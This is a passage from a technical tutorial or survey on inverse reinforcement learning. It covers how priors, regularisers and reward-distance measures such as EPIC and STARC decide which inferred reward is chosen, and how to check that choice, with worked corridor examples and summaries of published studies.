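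In the corridor, the demonstration visits cells 2, 1 and 0. A constant rate of change requires R1 − R2 = R0 − R1, and after normalisation the only reward that fits is (1, 0, −1), the same one that distance selects. The two match because each step of this demonstration covers one unit of distance, so time can replace the missing feature. The match depends on where the recording stops. If the recording includes one more step in cell 0, the penalty also counts the sudden halt at the goal, and the smoothest reward becomes (0.92, 0.14, −1.06).

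A weaker assumption is that the reward never falls during the demonstration. This keeps the normalised rewards between −30° and 30° on the corridor's arc, and none of these makes the agent prefer cell 2 to cell 1. It also rules out (0, −2, −1), under which the agent crosses a bad cell to reach a good one. Patients who choose surgery also go through something bad to reach something good, and if we penalised falling rewards, we would wrongly infer that they enjoy the operation more than the illness.

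*RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) restricts the reward along a trajectory in another way. It imitates an expert without a separate reward network by learning action values Q and computing the reward they imply, Q(s,a) − γV(s′), which is the value of an action minus the discounted value of the next state. Some earlier methods pulled these implied rewards towards fixed targets, such as +1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the learner's. RIZE penalises the squared distance from its targets, λ_E for the expert and λ_L for the learner, with weight c, and keeps moving each target towards the current average implied reward for its group.

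Once a target has caught up with its average, the penalty measures only the variance within the group. Nothing then ties down the overall level, and the two groups can drift apart. Let q be the expert's share of the data at a given state and action. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives an implied reward of

qλ_E + (1 − q)λ_L + (2q − 1)/(2c).

Karimi and Ebadzadeh state that the implied reward converges to a mixture of the two targets, which accounts for the first two terms. The third term comes from the part of the objective that separates expert from learner, and it disappears only where expert and learner are equally common. Where only the expert goes, the reward is 1/(2c) above the expert's target. If the expert and learner never overlapped, the target would follow the reward upwards without limit. The reward is therefore bounded only if the learner already behaves somewhat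 like the expert.

In tests on four simulated robots, Karimi and Ebadzadeh found that only their method, out of four compared, reached expert-level performance on the hardest robot, a humanoid, using three demonstrations. That comparison plots only the best quarter of episodes across five runs, which makes every method look better. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, adaptive targets for both groups worked better than an adaptive target for only one. These results concern imitation and don't show that the implied reward resembles the one the expert was trained on.

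### The smallest reward and the average reward

Without a trusted feature, an analyst can still single out one reward. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, where the average weights each state and action by how often the agent visits it in the long run. For a softmax agent, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives one compatible reward for each function v of the state, and finding the v that minimises this average is a least-squares problem with exactly one solution.

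Choosing the reward with the smallest average square removes all the freedom to shape in one step. Since shaping can shift the reward by a constant, the chosen reward must have a mean of zero. It therefore also has the smallest variance of any reward that fits the behaviour, and constraining the variance to a larger value can only add shaping to it.

For the softmax corridor agent, the least-squares reward depends on the action. Averaged over the agent's own choices, it is (0.12, −1.00, −1.67) for cells 0, 1 and 2. The reward that depends only on the cell was (0, −2.47, −1.90), with cell 1 the worst, and it reproduces exactly the same behaviour. The averaged least-squares rewards fall with distance, by 1.1 and then by 0.7, although the calculation did not use distance. A reward selected by distance would fall in equal steps. They fall because, at the least-squares solution, the total reward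 the agent collects on leaving a state equals γ times the total it collects on the way in. This spreads the reward along the agent's paths, so the trend is not evidence that the agent dislikes being far away.

The spreading does little harm in the chute test. The least-squares reward predicts that the agent steps into the chute 82 per cent of the time, which is between the predictions of log π(a|s) and the state-only reward.

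Belomestny and colleagues also work out how much data the method needs. With N observations, a state described by d numbers, and action values of smoothness β, the squared error shrinks roughly as N^(−2β/(2β+d)). For β = 2, halving this error takes about 3 times as much data when d = 2 and about 11 times as much when d = 10. They prove that no method can improve on this rate for a closely related problem where the shaping is known. Their work also suggests a compromise for an analyst who has candidate features but doesn't trust their signs, which is to select the compatible reward that comes closest to being a weighted sum of the features. The remaining distance measures how much of that reward the features can't express.

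Averaging over the feasible set may seem more even-handed than taking its smallest member. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the fact that a policy's return is linear in the reward. The policy that loses least on average over a set of rewards is therefore the one that is optimal for their average.

The feasible set is unbounded, so the average depends on where the analyst cuts it off. A common choice is to limit rewards to values between −1 and 1 and treat them all as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can favour some policies before any data arrive. A similar effect occurs in the corridor with independent Gaussian priors on the rewards of the three cells. Heading for the middle cell is optimal for 33 per cent of rewards, and heading for cell 0 is optimal for 32 per cent. The policy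 that stays put at both ends and moves from the middle to cell 0 is optimal for only 1.4 per cent.

They replace the box with limits on the values and on the losses from choosing worse actions, which gives every relevant policy the same weight. The average reward then has a simple formula. For an agent that always takes the best action, it is 1 for the action the agent took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In a state the agent never visited, every action gets 1 divided by the number of actions. For a maximum-entropy agent, the average reward is log π(a|s). Both rewards describe only the agent's habits. Indeed, Jeon and colleagues show that for an agent that also values the randomness of its choices, maximising log π(a|s) is the same as minimising the accumulated divergence from the expert's policy.

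In simulations on a 10×10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. Their method still tended to replay the expert's actions, much as a policy designed to mimic the expert did. The problem is starker in the corridor. With the goal shut, the average reward still gives 1 for each step from cell 2 to cell 1 and nothing for anything else the agent can do. The best plan under this reward is to move back and forth between the two cells forever, collecting 1 on every second step.

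Giving every policy equal weight is a strong assumption. It treats a purposeful route and an arbitrary list of moves as equally likely, but people infer rewards because they expect a simpler purpose to explain the behaviour. The average reward suits an analyst who wants a principled form of imitation.

### Matching the device to the knowledge

The table compares these methods with those based on averages, related rewards and known features. The last column gives the error most likely to go unnoticed with each method. These errors are easy to miss because the selected reward can still fit the recorded behaviour.

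| What the analyst knows | Device | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cares about few states, and zero has a meaning | Penalty on the sum of absolute rewards | It can't tell liking one place from disliking another |
| The agent's aims change rarely | Fewest switches | Small changes vanish when data are limited |
| A few unknown features drive changing aims | Low rank | Many sets of features give the same rewards |
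| Some behaviour is clearly worse | Return gap to a baseline | The baseline decides which states look bad |
| The task makes steady progress | Constant-rate or monotonic penalty | It hides bad stretches on the way to a good end |
| The average reward of some reference policy in every state | Statewise normalisation | A wrong reference misleads when transitions change |
| Which rewards are equal or opposite | Covariance-matrix prior | It spreads evidence between unrelated rewards |
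| The direction in which a feature acts | Covariance penalty | It assumes the strongest possible relation |
| Candidate features, but not their signs | Least squares, closest to the features | Shaping can imitate a feature |
| Only that the agent is softmax | Least-squares reward | Trends can come from the agent's paths |
| Nothing, and imitation is enough | Average reward, or adaptive targets as in RIZE | Habits persist after they stop making sense |

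## Checking whether the prior or the data produced the reward

A good fit doesn't show that the prior was right, so the analyst has to change the prior, the states in the comparison, or the environment, and see what happens to the reward and the behaviour it predicts.

### Refitting with a different prior

The easiest check is to run the method with no demonstrations and score the result the same way as the final reward. The soccer rewards inferred with the strong covariance matrix pass this check, because they were far more accurate than the prior's guess. The chasing game's correlations fail it, because the regulariser alone could have produced equally good ones. A score no better than the prior's isn't evidence that the demonstrations affected the result, although they may have.

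Outside a benchmark, the analyst has no true reward to compare against, but can hold back some demonstrations and compare how well the two rewards predict them. The analyst can also give the method a misleading record, such as one of players moving at random. If the fitted reward still looks like the expected one, it comes from the prior or the network's architecture.

The next check removes one term at a time. Without the mean constraint, only the reward's level should change, unless episodes can end early. Without the variance constraint, the reward may collapse to zero, which shows that the constraint was necessary but reveals little about the other terms. Testing the covariance penalty takes more than one run, because without the penalty the result depends on the optimiser's starting point. If the data determine the reward, runs from several starting points should agree even without the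 penalty. If they agree only with it, the penalty is producing the agreement. In the corridor, runs without the penalty would stop at different places along the arc of fitting rewards, whereas runs with it would all end at (1, 0, −1).

Varying the penalty's weight can make a reward look robust even though it came from the prior, as in the corridor, where every positive weight gives the same reward. The sweep should therefore continue through zero to negative weights, which reverse the assumed sign. It should also include a plausible but wrong feature, such as distance from cell 1.

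| Penalty favours rewards that | Selected reward | R0 − R2 | R1 − R2 | From cell 2, with cell 0 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fall with distance from cell 0 | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 1 | moves to cell 1 |
| rise with distance from cell 0 | (0.67, −1.15, 0.48) | 0.18 | −1.63 | stays in cell 2 |
| fall with distance from cell 1 | (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) | 1.73 | 1.73 | moves to cell 1 |

Cell 0 ranks above cell 2 in every row, and the data imply that ranking. The order of cells 1 and 2 changes between rows, so any claim about it comes from the prior. Both wrong penalties also end at the edge of the fitting arc, which is the warning sign mentioned earlier. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues ran this check with a good result when they reversed their distance guess and the robot still learned its task.

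If a particular prediction matters, the analyst can search for its largest and smallest values among all rewards that fit the data about equally well. A narrow range means that the data determine the prediction, whatever the prior.

### How correlation can mislead

Benchmark designers know the true reward and often report its correlation with the learned one. But potential shaping can change this correlation greatly without changing behaviour. For example, shaping the corridor reward R = (1, 0, −1) with c = −10R gives a move from s to s′ a reward of 9(R(s′) − R(s)). The table lists the seven possible moves.

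| Move | R | Shaped reward | Both, after EPIC's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | −9 | −0.9 |
| 2 → 1 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 → 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |

With equal weight on each move, the correlation between R and its shaped version is −0.5, even though an agent would behave identically under both rewards. An analyst who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that the method had learned nearly the opposite of the true reward.

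The last column uses a correction from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, first replaces each reward with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S and S′ are independently drawn states and A is a randomly drawn action. Shaping adds c(s) to every reward collected in s, so it also adds c(s) to the average reward in s, which the formula subtracts. The other two terms cancel −γc(s′) and the remaining constant in the same way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes scale, and reports the distance

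√((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. R and its shaped version are at distance 0. The rewards (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0), which explain behaviour in the open corridor equally well but lead to different behaviour when the goal is shut, are 0.52 apart over the same seven moves. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a 3×3 grid. Two rewards have the same best route if every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27 because one of them has a cliff beside that route. Under that reward, an agent that might slip should take a longer way round.

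Using EPIC does not fix the problem with the chasing game's correlations. If a reward depends only on the state, EPIC's correction turns it into γ(R(s′) − mean R), so when all states are equally likely, the EPIC distance depends only on the ordinary correlation. The reward that best satisfies the regulariser would be at an EPIC distance of 0.36 from the true reward, and the best published reward would be at 0.40 if its correlation was measured over the same states.

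EPIC's averages include moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Suppose a network has learned the shaped corridor reward perfectly for all seven possible moves but gives 0 for a jump from cell 0 to cell 2, where the formula gives −18. No agent can make that jump, but the error raises the network's EPIC distance to R from 0 to 0.51.

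Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances (the name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison) that use only the environment's real transitions. One version fixes any policy π, computes its values V under the reward, and forms

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)].

Van der Laan and colleagues' normalisation, with ν = π and g = 0, gives the same result. Each corrected reward is then divided by its length, the square root of its summed squares, and the distance between two rewards is the length of the difference between the results. In the corridor, let π be the policy of always staying put. Then V = 10R, and the corrected version of (1, 0, −1) is the shaped column in the table. Its length is 18, so the entries become 0, −0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Tripling the reward triples both the column and its length, so these numbers don't change. The distance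 to (1, −1, 0) is 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 2. The network's mistake about the impossible jump has no effect.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance between two rewards limits how much switching to a policy that one reward ranks higher can lose under the other. They measure this loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They also prove that when the distance is large, some such switch loses a large share. Neither guarantee holds for EPIC in this form. In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual losses was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC.

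STARC depends on the transitions, so the analyst should compute it for the environment where the reward will be used. When STARC is estimated from samples, the analyst also needs a baseline, which is the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself. The real distance is 0, so the estimate shows how much noise to expect. In a simulated robot-arm task, this baseline was 0.90 for the true reward, compared with a distance of 1.38 for a random reward.

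### States the demonstrations never reach

A comparison of two rewards covers only the states used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a deliberately bad reward for a maze, identical to the true one except for a large bonus at a spot on the wrong side of a wall. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 over states visited by an expert and 0.017 over states visited by a random walker. The distance rose to 0.397 over a mixture, in which the expert got round the wall and random moves then strayed from the path. A policy trained on the bad reward scored −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

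For a learned reward, the analyst should therefore compare fits from different priors both on demonstrated states and on states from random play or from policies trained on the learned rewards. If the fits agree on the demonstrated states but diverge elsewhere, the rewards elsewhere come from the priors. Agreement in both places is better evidence that the data produced the reward, unless every prior shares the same wrong feature. Samples are often too sparse to estimate the averages used in these reward distances. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses this problem.

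*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how the rewards learned by two methods can differ away from the demonstrations, which in this case were four paths to a goal at the centre of a plane. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a reward to separate the expert's steps from a learner's, gave high rewards along the four paths and uniformly low ones everywhere else. BC-IRL adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it copies the expert's actions. Because that policy explores during training, the reward has to guide it off the paths too, and the learned reward rose smoothly towards the goal from every side.

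Both rewards led new policies close to the goal from the original starting area. From new starting points, the average final error was 0.04 with the bowl and 0.53 with the AIRL reward, although AIRL's three runs varied widely. With three times the training, the AIRL policies got to within 0.08. So the AIRL reward had the goal in roughly the right place, but it helped a policy only once the policy happened to reach one of the old paths.

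### Features that only accompany the cause

A feature can predict the reward in every demonstration even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. Agents trained on this game can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. An analyst who used "distance from the right-hand wall" as the known feature would find that it fitted every recorded game.

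In other cases the feature matters, but its relation to the reward reverses in situations the demonstrations don't cover. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for a simulated robot that feeds a patient. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the spoon's signed position along that line fit the data about as well as its distance from the mouth. The network learned the signed position, so its reward kept increasing as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head, and the trained robot tried to move the spoon there.

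Tien and colleagues used 52,326 simulated comparisons per task, and the rewards they learned predicted unseen comparisons very well. They then trained policies on the learned rewards and on the true rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
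| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training can't explain the failures, because the bad policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the good ones. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, which earned 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. Joint speed had a very weak positive correlation with reward in the training data, and spinning pushed joint speeds far beyond any in that data.

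Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal in the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was also relevant. For scratching, it helped to give the network a direct signal that a scratch had occurred. In both cases, knowing which features matter helped more than additional data.

Simulated raters who made mistakes or undervalued early events made the policies worse, while the reward models' validation accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5 per cent. Measured by EPIC distance, the rewards learned from noisy raters were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect raters on the states used to learn the rewards, but further from it on the states that the trained policies reached.

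Pooling several experts' demonstrations also creates false features. If most of the experts happen to favour one route, the fitted reward may treat the route itself as valuable. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) keeps the experts' data separate and penalises features whose weights would have to change to fit any one expert best. On a grid where three groups took different routes to the same corner, one of them far more often than the others, ordinary methods overfitted to the recorded paths. With the penalty, the reward reflected all three routes. The method relies on the experts differing in what is incidental, so it would not have helped the feeding robot, where everyone approaches from the front.

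### New dynamics and new opponents

The most demanding check is to train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward under changed conditions. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards earned about −5, as good as the expert. New policies trained on the finished rewards earned −27 and −31, even in the same maze. The rewards had worked only for the moves that the original policies made.

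Ovinnikov and colleagues learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten demonstrations each, then retrained the robots with altered body masses, joints, motors or friction. With altered masses, a two-legged walker trained on the plain AIRL reward scored −3 under the true reward. A general smoothness penalty raised this to 3,388 and the invariance penalty to 4,163. For a one-legged hopper, the scores were 78, 3,383 and 3,335, so almost any regulariser would have worked there. The invariance penalty made no significant difference during the original training and helped only in the transfer test. They chose the penalty's weight separately for each robot and reported the best performers, which an analyst could not do without the true reward.

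The test also needs three baselines: a policy trained on the true reward where one exists, a policy trained on the prior alone, and the old policy reused without retraining. Szot and colleagues tested AIRL on a task where a robot arm had to reach points well outside the demonstrated region. New policies trained on the AIRL reward succeeded 34 per cent of the time and AIRL's old policy 38 per cent, so inferring a reward gained nothing over reusing the old policy. With their own method, new policies succeeded 76 per cent of the time and the old policy 48 per cent.

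Shehab and colleagues' altered grids and Lazzati and Metelli's reversed arrow actions, both from 2025, are newer tests of this kind.

In a game, changing a player's opponent changes that player's environment. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) fit each player's reward separately while holding the others' behaviour fixed. They tested this on Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing and crash if neither swerves. From a record in which one driver swerved and the other went straight, the method inferred that the first likes swerving (0.255 against −0.245) and the second likes going straight (0.267 against −0.233), whatever the other does. These rewards explain the record perfectly, but if the second driver started to swerve, a first driver with the inferred reward would keep swerving, whereas a real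 Chicken player would go straight.

They also simulated an auction with four bidders, in which the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. After learning one bidder's reward, they replaced the rivals with others who valued the item less.

| Basis for bidding | Payoff, original rivals | Payoff, new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Old strategy reused | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Learned reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
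| Learned reward, one unknown valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural-network reward did no better than the old strategy against new rivals. The other learned reward was based on the assumption that a winning bidder gets their valuation minus the price, so only one number had to be inferred. It came within 0.006 of the true reward. As in soccer, the designers had built the assumed structure into the game, so the result shows only how much a correct restriction helps.

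### Aims or mistakes?

All these checks take for granted some account of how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this procedure a planner and ask whether an observer could work out the planner and the reward together. Any behaviour has at least three cheap explanations:

- The agent is perfectly rational, and its reward pays 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else.
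- The agent is perfectly anti-rational. It minimises a reward that is the negative of the previous one.
- The agent follows a fixed habit, and its reward is zero everywhere.

A preference for simplicity doesn't rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and prove that all three are within a constant of the simplest explanation. "Maximise", "minimise" and "ignore" are short instructions, and the rest of the program only has to describe the behaviour. They argue that the true explanation of a human is probably longer, since it has to produce the same behaviour and also identify which parts of it are mistakes. More observation doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

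One reply to the theorem is that its constant can be large enough to matter and depends on the programming language. This makes the theorem less decisive in practice, but gives no reason to expect the constant to favour the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour, such as that people's expressions of regret usually mark real mistakes.

The constraints on rewards in the earlier sections exclude some explanations of the behaviour. A reward that depends only on the state can't simply assign a high value to each action the agent takes. A positive variance excludes the zero reward. In the corridor, a rule that rewards fall with distance excludes an anti-rational agent that heads for cell 0, because that agent would need a higher reward in cell 2 than in cell 0. But none of these constraints excludes a planner that ignores the reward, because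 such a planner is compatible with every reward. Excluding it requires an assumption about the planner.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried to learn the planner by training a neural network, using either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the agent is close to rational. This inferred rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a network lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. An observer may also know something about how the agent works inside, which is new evidence because two agents can behave identically but work differently inside. Inferring the agent's aims from that evidence also requires assumptions.

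Skalse and Abate worked out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) which errors in the observer's assumed planner are harmless. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, a wrong temperature still leaves the policies in the right order, but a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities may not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they used STARC distances to show that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

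This can happen when behaviour is nearly random. If a softmax agent with τ = 1 picks the left of two options 51 per cent of the time, it values left 0.04 more than right. If it picks left 49 per cent of the time, it values left 0.04 less. A tiny error in the observed frequencies, or in the model of them, is therefore enough to reverse the inferred reward. If the analyst then fixes the variance at a standard value and lets the temperature adjust, both differences are scaled up to the standard size but keep their opposite signs.

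If the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor, otherwise harmless shaping makes the inferred reward wrong. Suppose the agent's true discount factor is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.8. With τ = 1, every reward that fits the behaviour has the form log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.8E[v(s′)]. This is a reward that is correct for the true discount factor plus an extra 0.1E[v(s′)], as if the agent also cared about reaching states with a high v. The behaviour doesn't constrain v, so the prior determines v and therefore the size and direction of the error.

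Restricting the reward to states does not remove the problem. The softmax corridor agent had rewards of (0, −2.47, −1.90) with a discount factor of 0.9. If the analyst assumes 0.6 instead, rewards of (0, −3.69, −3.89) fit the same choices perfectly too, and cell 1 is now better than cell 2. The predicted chance that the agent moves from cell 2 to cell 1 when the goal is shut rises from 38 to 53 per cent, passing 50 per cent when the assumed discount factor drops below about 0.66. An analyst unsure of the discount factor can vary it in the same way as the penalty's weight and report only the predictions that hold across the plausible range.
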